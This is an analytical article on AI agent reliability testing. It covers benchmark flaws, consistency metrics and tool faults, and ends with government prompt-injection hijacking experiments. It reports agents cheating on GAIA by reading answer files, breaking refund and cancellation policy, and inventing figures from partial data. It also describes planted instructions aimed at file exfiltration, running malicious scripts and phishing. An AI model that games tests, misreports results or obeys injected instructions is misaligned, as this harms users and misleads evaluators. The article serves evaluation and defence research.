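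Models have improved a great deal since then. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) ran several recent models three times on each task in a revised version of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 87% of its airline runs and 81% of its shop runs, and the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B passed 87% and 89%. On a Japanese translation, Claude Fable 5 passed 91% and 85%. The tasks and the simulated customer have changed since 2024, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with GPT-4o's, but the improvement is much too large for those changes to explain.

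Consistency has improved too, although a gap remains. A Princeton University research group has measured 15 agents on a cleaned set of 26 airline tasks for its Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). HAL's *GPT-5.5* page reports an average success rate of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task's consistency is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 when half succeed.

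These two numbers fit three runs per task, with the same result all three times on 21 of the 26 tasks. GPT-5.5 must then have succeeded every time on 18 or 19 tasks, for a pass^3 of 69% or 73%, and at least once on 23 or 24, for a pass@3 of 88% or 92%. Cubing the average success rate would have given a pass^3 of only 50%. GPT-5.5 therefore got the same result every time on most tasks, but its results varied between runs on about a fifth. Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model it covers.

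In one example of a split result from OpenRouter, a customer asked to cancel a basic economy ticket bought more than 24 hours earlier without insurance. The airline's policy forbids this cancellation. In one run, GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, cited the 24-hour rule and refused. In another, it looked at the same reservation, cancelled it and promised a $208 refund.

As scores on the original tasks have risen, harder versions have appeared. In the telecom tasks of Sierra's *τ²-bench* (June 2025), the customer has tools too, and the agent has to talk them through fixing their own phone. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (March 2026) added a bank whose policies are spread across 698 documents. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the banking tasks, and only 40% even when Sierra gave it exactly the documents it needed. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) asks AI systems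 to build the customer-service agent themselves. The agents built by the best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 23.9% of their test conversations, compared with 82.2% for agents written by experts.

### Errors in the test itself

Some of the failures in these results were caused by errors in the tasks. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page describes the kinds of error. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to break the policy, for example by cancelling a flight that wasn't eligible for cancellation. Some tasks were ambiguous, and some were impossible because they referred to dates that had already passed.

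Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore used only the 26 remaining tasks for their main results, which they compared with results on the full set. Every agent was more accurate on the clean tasks. In an earlier round with 13 agents, the top success rate was 58.8% on Princeton HAL's full set and 83.1% on the clean one. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page gives that model's results on the clean tasks, and Princeton HAL also published the model's results on all 50. The model ran each task five times.

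| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 51.6% | 67.7% |
| Calibration (1 is best) | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Tasks with the same outcome in all five runs | 44% | 54% |

Calibration, which measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, improved for almost all the agents. This is because an agent that solves a task and rightly reports high confidence looks overconfident if a wrong answer key marks it as having failed. Safety scores also improved for almost all the agents. Consistency rose for GPT-5.2, but Rabanser and colleagues found no reliable improvement across agents in either consistency or robustness, which is how well performance holds up when the wording or tools change.

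Errors in a test can raise or lower an agent's measured consistency. A good agent fails every time if the answer key is wrong, which makes it look perfectly consistent, but it can look erratic if the task is ambiguous. Yano and colleagues give the example of a customer who has several payment cards and whose instruction doesn't say which one to use. The agent has to pick one, and it matches the answer key only by luck.

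So a low score on the full set was weak evidence that an agent was bad at the job or overconfident. The evidence that agents are inconsistent is stronger, because the inconsistency remained after the faulty tasks were removed. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the 26 remaining tasks may also be easier, since complicated tasks give their writers more chances to make mistakes.

Repairing the tasks avoids this problem. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks in the revised test were still invalid, and fixed them while translating the test into Japanese. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 5 of 18 runs on six faulty airline tasks in English, and 14 of 18 on the repaired Japanese versions. The translation can't explain the gain, because the model did worse in Japanese (85%) than in English (95%) on the 41 tasks that needed no repair. The six faulty tasks accounted for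 13 of its 19 failed airline runs in English, so its overall score of 87% made it look more than twice as likely to fail as it was on the sound tasks.

The scoring software also had a flaw, and this one favoured the agents. When a model returned an empty reply or a garbled tool call, the software treated it as a technical fault, retried up to three times and then left the run out of the average. The small model Qwen3.5-4B ended half of its airline runs with empty replies and still scored 93.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted those runs as failures, its score fell to 28.7%. The strongest models' scores barely changed. Testers should decide in advance which faults to count as the agent's failures, because an empty reply does not help a real customer.

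Princeton HAL also had to correct its own results. According to its *TAU-bench Airline* page, it withdrew every score for one type of agent in December 2025 because the file of worked examples it gave the agent contained tasks from the test.

Still, many failures are the agent's fault. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists some from the agent that was later withdrawn. In one, the agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget. In another, it refunded $200 for a delayed flight when its instructions allowed $100. Seeing the test examples could have inflated this agent's success rate, but it doesn't excuse these errors. Reading the transcripts is the practical way to tell the agent's errors from the test's, starting with any task that every strong agent fails on every run. Such a task may just be hard, or its answer key may be wrong.

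### The simulated customer

In τ-bench, both the agent and the simulated customer can cause results to vary between runs. In the original experiments, Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the customer's to 1 so that the customer would phrase its requests differently in each run, as real customers do. As a result, pass^k measures the agent and the simulated customer together, and an agent can fail because the customer made a mistake.

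OpenRouter reports that its simulated customer sometimes ends the conversation before the agent has finished, reveals its hidden instructions or keeps a stuck agent going until the run hits its limit of 200 steps. In the Japanese shop tasks, the agent GLM-5.2 failed 63 of 342 runs. Yano and colleagues used another model to classify the failures, and it attributed 36 to the simulated customer and 23 to the agent. The model may have misclassified some failures, and simulated customers seem to follow their instructions less faithfully in Japanese than in English. Even so, an 18% failure rate like this one can't be taken as the agent's own error rate.

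Simulated customers can also make the test too easy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 original tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the same role. The models were more cooperative than the people. They tended to give all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they quietly adjusted where a person would have objected. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this inflates agents' success rates.

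The size of the effect depends on the model playing the customer. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rate with each simulated customer to its success rate with people. The average gap was about 10 percentage points with GPT-4o as the customer and 17 with GPT-5.1, while different groups of people differed from one another by about 8. So GPT-4o produced fairly realistic success rates, even though it didn't talk much like a person. GPT-5.1 talked and reacted to the agent's mistakes more like a person, but produced less realistic success rates. Scores from tests with different simulated customers therefore shouldn't be compared directly. A company with its own transcripts can check whether its simulated customers behave like its real ones, and can run the same tasks with two or three models as the customer to see whether the results hold.

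The simulated and recruited customers follow scripts about ordinary problems with an order or a flight. Some ask for things the policy forbids, and may ask again after a refusal, but they aren't trying to defeat the agent. Rabanser and colleagues also limit their study to natural variation and accidental faults, and exclude attacks. An agent with a pass^8 of 95% on these tasks would be dependable with customers like the simulated ones, but it might still give in to someone who tried twenty versions of the same false story.

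## Reworded requests and failing tools: the Princeton reliability study

Repeating an identical task shows how much an agent's behaviour varies when nothing else changes. But real customers rarely phrase a request the same way twice, and the tools an agent relies on sometimes time out or return damaged data. Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton researchers whose airline results appear in the previous section, also tested for these problems. They gave each of 15 models twelve scores and concluded that two years of rapid gains in success rates had brought only small gains in reliability. The scores are useful for finding weaknesses, but several of them depend on an agent's success rate more than the researchers suggest, and the test of failing tools was much milder than it looks.

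### Four dimensions of reliability

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet suit agents. People disagree about what counts as a failure when an agent reaches the right result by an unsafe route, and nobody can list in advance all the requests, tools and web pages an agent will meet. The researchers therefore looked at what aviation, nuclear power, car making and similar industries check before they approve a system. Four concerns kept recurring:

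- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when someone repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness is how well it performs when the wording, the tools or the data format change but the task doesn't.
- Predictability is whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

### Measuring consistency

The outcome consistency score from the airline results is based on variance. With p again the share of a task's runs that succeed, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. The researchers divide the variance by that maximum, subtract the result from 1, and average over tasks:

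outcome consistency = 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on a task scores (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04, close to the minimum. At 90%, it scores 0.64. The previous section compared two agents that each succeed 60% of the time. Agent A, which always succeeds on the same tasks, would score 1, and Agent B would score 0.04.

These figures apply when the tester knows p exactly, but five runs give only a rough estimate of it. An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures, so its measured score is always above 0.

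| Successes in five runs | Score | Chance for a coin-flip agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 | 20 in 32 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 | 10 in 32 |
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 2 in 32 |

An agent that succeeds half the time has an expected score of (20 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.36 + 2 × 1)/32 = 0.2 from five runs. For an agent with success rate p, the expected score from K runs is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K, so one that succeeds 60% of the time can expect 0.23 from five runs. GPT-5.5's published airline results are consistent with only three runs, from which an agent that succeeds half the time would score 0.33 on average. A reader can remove this bias by replacing a published score S with (KS − 1)/(K − 1), which turns a score of 0.70 from five runs into about 0.63.

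An earlier version of the study had a worse problem, because its formula gave a consistency score of 0 to every task on which the runs weren't unanimous. Four successes out of five therefore scored the same as an even split. Several readers noticed, and Princeton HAL corrected the scores, so consistency figures quoted from the preprint aren't comparable with the current ones.

Two agents with the same outcomes can still take different steps, so the researchers also compare trajectories. One measure looks at the mix of actions. It takes the share of each type of action in two runs, P and Q, and computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

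JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the runs have no type of action in common. The other measure compares the order of actions using the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. The researchers divide this distance by the length of the longer sequence. For both measures, they average over all pairs of runs and subtract the result from 1.

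Suppose a refund agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, checks the policy and pays. In another run, it looks up the order, checks the policy, verifies the customer and pays. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so the mix score is 1. Moving the verification step takes one deletion and one insertion, so the order score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The difference is harmless here, but an agent that paid first and verified the customer afterwards would also get a mix score of 1.

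A final measure, resource consistency, covers swings in cost and time. Overall consistency is the average of the outcome, trajectory and resource scores.

### Measuring robustness, predictability and safety

Robustness is a ratio of success rates, capped at 1:

robustness = min(success rate with changes / normal success rate, 1)

An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests scores 0.9, the ratio of the second rate to the first. The researchers calculate this ratio separately for rewording, changed data formats and tool faults. Because it uses averages, it can miss changes in individual tasks. If rewording makes the agent fail ten more tasks but succeed at ten it had failed before, the score is still 1, though twenty customers would get a different result.

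To measure predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is in its answer, from 0 to 100. Calibration measures whether the stated confidence matches the success rate. To calculate it, the researchers group the runs by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, average the gaps, weighted by group size, and subtract the result from 1. Discrimination measures whether confidence separates successful runs from failed ones. It is the share of all pairs of one successful and one failed run in which the agent was more confident in the successful run, so random confidence scores would give about 0.5.

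An agent can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination. If it succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every task, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers need checking. The Brier score combines the two measures. It is 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The first agent would score 0.79. An agent with the same success rate that reported 95% confidence on its successes and 30% on its failures would score 0.97.

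Calibration can also improve even if the agent gets no better at judging when it will fail. An agent that always reports 90% confidence has a calibration of 0.3 if it succeeds 20% of the time and 0.9 if it succeeds 80% of the time. Newer models are therefore better calibrated partly because they succeed more often.

Safety follows the usual formula for risk:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

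GPT-4o reads the record of each run and judges whether the agent broke rules, such as a ban on cancelling bookings without the customer's consent. The worst violation in a run is scored 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for severity. One agent broke rules on 6% of tasks with an average severity of 0.53, for a safety score of 0.97. An agent that caused a disaster on one task in a hundred and otherwise behaved perfectly would score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and recommend treating it as a separate requirement. The scale still understates disasters, because the gravest violation counts only four times as much as the mildest, while real mistakes can range from losing a few pounds to losing a company's records.

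The researchers also suggest that their metrics could have warned of the Replit deletion, through severity analysis and through rewording the instruction not to delete the database. This is plausible, but the test scenarios would have needed to include a production database that the agent could delete and some reason for it to try.

### How the researchers ran the tests

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked on the 26 clean airline tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. GAIA is much more open-ended than the airline tasks because an agent can look for an answer anywhere on the web.

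The researchers ran each task five times, with temperature at zero where the model allowed it. This setting removes one source of variation, so they warn that the results may overestimate the reliability of agents that perform best at a higher temperature.

For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. One version of a question about the population of Paris reads "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". For the format test, software renamed fields and reformatted dates and times, so a departure at "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". For the fault test, software was set to interfere with 20% of tool calls, mostly with timeouts, server errors, rate limits and lost connections.

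While preparing the final results, the researchers found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The correct answers were in a file that agents could open, the paths of some files contained the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that had copies of the answers. The researchers closed these routes and added a missing software component, without which agents had failed every task involving an Excel spreadsheet.

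### What the researchers found

The paper shows most of its results as charts, but Princeton HAL publishes the numbers behind them. The newest models on its tracker came out in April and May 2026, so the results don't cover the stronger models released since.

| Score | Lowest of 15 agents | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 16.7% | 52.8% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
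| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score, rose moderately on the airline tasks over the period and hardly at all on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues take the slow rise as evidence that developers need to work on reliability directly. However, gains in overall reliability and success rates are hard to compare directly because the two measures are on different scales. Even the weakest agent had an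 overall reliability of 0.69, which left far less room for improvement than its success rate of 16.7%.

All 15 agents repeated their mix of actions more consistently than the order of those actions. The researchers call this pattern "what but not when" and see it as a weakness in planning. However, part of the gap comes from how they measure it. Any change in the mix also changes the sequence, and the Levenshtein measure penalises it at least as heavily, so the order score can never be higher than the mix score. The size of the gap, which ranges from 0.09 to 0.19, is the evidence that order does vary.

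Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, found a larger gap when they moved the description of a software problem from the agent's instructions to an issue tracker it had to look up. The coding agent Codex, running GPT-5-mini, scored 0.97 for its mix of actions and 0.58 for their order. On the software tasks, the differences between runs came mostly at the start, while the agent was still exploring. On some data tasks, another agent still varied late in the run, while it was assembling its results. Late variation is more worrying because the agent has less time left to notice a mistake.

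Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more. Some of the difference probably has a simpler explanation, which is that a model that nearly always fails has very consistent outcomes. The agent with a success rate of 16.7% had an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15. Under the formula, its score could not be lower than (2 × 0.167 − 1)² = 0.44, however its successes were spread over the tasks, while an agent with a 50% success rate could score as low as 0. Outcome consistency therefore depends partly on capability, and testers should read it alongside the success rate.

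### Rewording and metamorphic testing

Rewording a request without changing its meaning is a form of metamorphic testing, which computer scientists introduced in 1998 for programs whose correct output the tester doesn't know. A tester may not know the sine of 37.2 degrees but does know that it equals the sine of 142.8 degrees, so if a program gives different answers for the two, at least one is wrong. Testers call a known relationship like this one a metamorphic relation.

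*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes 191 relations for language models and a trial of 36 of them on three models, with about 560,000 tests. In many of these relations, the answer should stay the same when the tester changes the input, such as by paraphrasing a question. In others, the answer should change in a known way, such as reversing when the tester swaps two people in a sentence about who employs whom.

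*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) applies such relations to agents by comparing end states. If a user asks for a meeting "tomorrow at nine" in one run and gives the full date in another, both runs should leave the same meeting in the calendar. The variations include synonyms, reordered requirements, irrelevant details and corrections partway through the request.

A metamorphic relation alone can't show that an agent is right, because an agent that books the wrong day both times satisfies it. Gupta therefore also checks each end state against the task's known goal. When nobody knows the correct result, comparing the two runs can still reveal inconsistency with little effort.

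A paraphrase also has to keep the meaning of the original request. Raj and colleagues warn that a paraphrase can subtly change the task and that this is difficult to check. One of the Princeton study's published paraphrases does change the task, though it isn't in the style that the researchers used for their main results. The original request mentions "3 checked bags", while the paraphrase mentions "a few bags with me" and gives the total as three, but doesn't say that they are checked. This matters to an airline that charges for checked bags. It would be sensible for an agent to ask about this, but the agent could then fail a test that assumed both requests were the same. People therefore need to read at least a sample of machine-written paraphrases before using them to judge an agent.

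Gupta's experiment was smaller than the Princeton study. It used 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and ran each one twice in every condition. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old. Each was tested in two agent designs, ReAct and Reflexion. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. In Reflexion, it also writes a critique of its own failures. The experiment had 1,280 runs in total.

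The success rate with Gemini fell from 96.9% (155 of 160 runs) with the original wording to 88.1% (141 of 160) with the heaviest rewording. This gives a robustness ratio of 0.91, well within the range of the Princeton results. Each task had eight runs at each level of rewording, so the 14 extra failures could have come from as few as two tasks. The result is good evidence that rewording can lower an agent's success rate, but it is a weak basis for predicting the size of the drop for a different agent.

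Rewording requests hurt performance more on GAIA than on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline agent has few tools, so it usually still takes the right action when it slightly misreads a request, while an agent on the open web may start an entirely different search. An agent that handles rewording well in a narrow customer-service test may therefore handle it less well once it has a browser.

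Raj and colleagues found almost the opposite of the Princeton study. Their agents coped fairly well with rewording but broke down under some format changes. When function calls had to be in XML instead of JSON, two common formats for structured data, the success rate of the agent OpenHands running the model Kimi K2 fell to 0.1%, because it kept producing XML with missing brackets and mismatched tags. The Princeton format changes were much milder. For example, software renamed a tool's inputs and translated the agent's calls back before running them. The size of a rewording and the size of a format change can't be measured on a common scale, so neither study shows which is the greater danger in general. A company can learn more by testing the changes it expects, such as the next version of its own order system.

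### Failing tools

The two reliability studies also seem to disagree about tool faults. In Rabanser and colleagues' study, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal success rate when tools failed. Gupta concluded that faults did more damage than rewording, with losses of 7.5% for ReAct and 10% for Reflexion.

Much of this difference may come from what the agents actually saw. In the Princeton software, a fault begins on 20% of calls, but the published code then retries the call up to three times before telling the agent. These retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls that return a fault to the agent is therefore

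0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2%. An agent that makes ten calls has roughly a 19% chance of seeing even one fault. Nine in ten of these are explicit errors, such as a timeout, so damaged or missing data appears in only about one call in 500. The near-perfect scores show that agents can cope with occasional, obvious faults that the software around them has mostly repaired. Gupta's software passed faults straight to the agent, at a rate of 17.5% of calls in its medium setting.

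However, Gupta's own results on faults are hard to reconcile. In a separate trial with 80 runs for each type of fault, agents succeeded in 96.25% of runs with a mixture of faults, close to the 96.9% with the original wording in the main experiment. The larger losses come from results that also include reworded tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Gupta also names rate limits as the most damaging type of fault, but they caused only two more failures than the mixture did.

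A later study, *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files and databases, each with an alternative route to the answer. The researchers interfered with one chosen tool call per task. Some faults could clear up on a retry, while others persisted until the agent found a different route. Across 2,100 runs, the agents reached the right answer 19% to 68% of the time, depending on the model.

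The type of fault strongly affected how agents failed. When the system denied access to a file, agents admitted failure in 78% of runs and gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 15%. When it returned only part of the data, they gave such an answer in 38% of runs. In one run, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750 because it had received only half the rows, with no indication that the rest were missing. Even DeepSeek-V4, the agent that recovered most often, gave wrong or unsupported answers in 27% of the runs with partial data.

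Kaynar and colleagues then added a second, stronger model to supervise the agents, along with code that checked whether the figures in an answer matched what the tools had returned. Correct recoveries rose from 46% to 56%, and wrong or unsupported answers fell from 17% to 11%. But a check that recomputes a total from the rows the agent received will also get $32,000. Catching that error requires independent information, such as the number of rows the file should contain.

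A tester also needs to know what agents do when nothing is wrong. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 tasks and injected at most one fault in each run. The agents treated a result as a problem in 91% of runs with an explicit error, 59% of runs with a plausible but wrong value, and 27% of runs with no injected fault. The last figure is partly due to errors that the test environments produced on their own. Wrong values therefore raised the rate by only about 32 percentage points over this baseline. Instructing the agents to check every result made no measurable difference.

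Kraishan found a similar need for a baseline when measuring recovery. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63% of the time. Removing a tool was the only fault that clearly lowered this rate, with 40% of runs ending in the same state as a fault-free run. A tester who compared each faulty run with a single fault-free run would have blamed the other faults for differences that also occur without faults.

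The worst losses came from an experiment with persistent faults. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based their mixture of faults on problem reports from 1,774 open-source projects that offer tools to agents. About 91% of the faults were permanent, so retrying could not fix them. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The researchers call this a stress test because people are more likely to report a fault that persists than one that disappears. Some tasks may also be impossible to finish when an essential tool stays broken, and a low score on those tasks doesn't mean that the agent handled the fault badly.

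An agent may also have had no chance to discover the problem. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though a later tool result contradicted the false data in only one of them. The agent ignored evidence only in that run. Testers should therefore record what the agent could have learned after the fault, as well as whether it succeeded.

"Faults in 20% of calls" is therefore too vague a description of a test. Testers should report how many faults reached the agent, whether they were visible, how long they lasted, and whether the agent had another way to complete the task. They should also count failures the agent admits separately from wrong answers, because a person who is told that data is missing can act on that.

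Testers need to reproduce a fault to check whether a repair works. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a tool that records an agent's run, corrupts a chosen tool result and runs the agent again. It reuses the recorded results while the agent makes the same calls, and switches back to the live tools when the agent makes a different one. A developer can then add a safeguard and test it against the same fault. Across 120 scenarios, the best of five agents passed 105 and the weakest passed 77, and most failures involved an agent confidently using bad data. An agent may still behave differently on the next run, so one successful repeat doesn't prove that the repair works.

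### Does capability bring reliability?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate attention until agents are perfectly accurate. A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so at that point making models more capable would be enough. They say today's agents are far from that on realistic tasks. Researchers also keep making harder tests as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, two agents with the same success rate can still differ in ways that matter to a user, as Agents A and B do.

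The reply is right in principle, but their own data shows that more capable agents tend to be more reliable. The six agents with the highest success rates also have the highest overall reliability, and the rankings of all 15 agents by success rate and by reliability have a correlation of about 0.9. Some of this is built into the scores, since calibration tends to improve when an overconfident agent succeeds more often. Still, success rates alone predict fairly well which agents are more reliable.

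The discrimination scores are the best evidence for measuring reliability separately from success rate. The agent with the highest success rate, 80.0%, scored only 0.54, so its confidence was almost useless for picking out its failures. An agent with a success rate of 74.6% scored 0.75. If a company sends doubtful cases to human staff, the second agent could be the better choice even though it fails more often, because people would catch more of its mistakes.

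Experiments with faults also had mixed results. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, the larger of two Llama models recovered more often than the smaller one (33% of the time compared with 19%) and gave fewer wrong answers. But although Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4, it gave wrong or unsupported answers in 19% of runs, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

Iannillo and colleagues compared two versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, one about six times the size of the other, and found that the larger kept no greater share of its normal score when tools failed. The two scored almost the same when the tools worked, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a much more capable model would cope with failing tools. The estimate was also too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from size.

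Extra reasoning also doesn't reliably help an agent notice that something has gone wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were generally more reliable than others. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families. The reasoning models changed their plans more often after a fault, but their rate of noticing faults was 9 points lower. These effects offset each other, so both groups recovered at about the same rate.

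Greater capability seems to improve most kinds of reliability, but by different amounts. More capable agents fail less often, which matters a great deal, but they aren't consistently better at recognising their remaining failures. A company also can't tell from a success rate whether its agent will admit that data is missing or invent an answer.

### Identical steps and the missing attacker

Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming assistant that produced the same ideas every time would score well for consistency but be useless. Even when a task has one right answer, an agent that can take several routes may cope better with obstacles than one that always follows the same plan. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and say that users can weight each score differently or leave it out. They suggest treating trajectory consistency as a diagnostic when flexibility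 is valuable.

This flexibility is most valuable when tools fail. An agent that finds a file locked has to change its steps to finish the task, so a high score for repeating identical steps could be a bad sign in a fault test. For a refund agent, it makes more sense to require a few fixed rules, such as verifying the customer before paying, and let the other steps vary. A company that must explain each decision to an auditor may have reason to be stricter.

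The study's robustness scores also depend on who chooses the changes to the requests and tools. Rabanser and colleagues averaged over ordinary rewordings and accidental faults, which suits a company that wants to know how well an agent will serve its typical customers. A hostile user would keep only the wording that got the result they wanted. The researchers did not test hostile users, and they leave prompt injection, malicious tools and poisoned data to future research.

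## Attackers who try again: government and competition tests of agent hijacking

The usual attack on an agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read while working for someone else. Agents are vulnerable because a language model receives its developer's rules, its user's request and any outside material as one stream of text. It has no reliable way to tell the parts it should obey from those it should only read.

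Published success rates for these attacks run from 0% to 95%, and the rate for a single model can vary almost as widely. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one coding test in early 2026. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attackers who had 200 tries and faced no extra safeguards succeeded 78.6% of the time. To interpret either figure, a reader needs to know what the agent was doing, how many tries the attacker had, and whether the attacker could revise a failed attack.

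### How a hijacking test works

A hijacking test gives the agent an ordinary job, such as summarising an inbox. The tester plants a hostile instruction in the material the agent has to read, for example to send private files to a stranger. After the run, the tester checks whether the agent carried out the instruction, ideally by looking at what changed in the environment. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which it did. The tester should also record whether the agent finished the ordinary job, because an agent can avoid the attack by refusing to open any email, which also stops it from doing the job.

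Much of this work began with AgentDojo, an open-source test set that researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the chat service Slack and a bank, each with its own tools, ordinary tasks and hostile goals. It also includes some standard attacks, so anyone can compare models on the same test. But these attacks are public and don't change, so a good score doesn't show whether a model is harder to hijack in general or has only learned to resist attacks of that kind.

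### The US government's experiment

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST and later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an experiment that distinguished between these two possibilities for one model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks.

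The staff first spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding more dangerous goals for the attacker. The attacker tried to make the agent run a program from an untrusted address, send away all of the user's cloud files, or email a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was meeting. The agent often did these things.

They then worked with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to develop new attacks for this model. They wrote the attacks using a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The model had not changed, so the 11% had mostly measured how well it coped with old attacks.

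Holding some tasks back makes this result much more convincing, because an attack that only exploited a quirk of the practice tasks would have done badly on the others. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the target system. The experiment covered one model that is now two years old, so the 81% figure doesn't show how current models perform. Still, the size of the gap is a good reason to distrust a low score on attacks the developer could have seen in advance.

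### What 25 tries add

Most hijacking tests at the time, including AgentDojo, tried each attack once, but an attacker can often send the same email again for nothing. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the tries are independent, an attack that works 5% of the time would succeed at least once in 25 tries with probability 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. This is pass@k from the τ-bench section, counting the attacker's successes instead of the agent's.

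CAISI measured the effect of repeated attempts by trying attacks with five different hostile goals 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over 25. The formula gives a much larger increase, because an attacker with an independent 57% chance on every try would be practically certain to succeed within 25.

The formula fails because some cases are more vulnerable than others. If attacks had a 71% chance of success on each try in 80% of the cases and never worked in the other 20%, the average success rate would be 57% after one try and 80% after 25, as CAISI found. The real mixture was probably more complicated, but any such variation makes the result lower than the formula predicts. Multiplying an average success rate gave the wrong pass^8 for Agent A for the same reason.

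Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern a year later. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. The formula's estimate was close for ten attempts but much too high for 100, by which point attacks had already succeeded in most of the easy cases.

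The formula can also underestimate the success rate. CAISI repeated the same attacks, so its 25 tries measured only variation in the agent's behaviour. An attacker who learns from each failure can make the next try more likely to succeed. But a defender may notice the failures and block the sender, so later tries may never reach the agent. To measure the success rate after 25 tries, a tester has to make all 25 in roughly the way a real attacker would.

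The average also hides which attacks succeeded. CAISI's five goals were:

- sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient
- downloading and running a malicious script
- sending someone a two-factor login code
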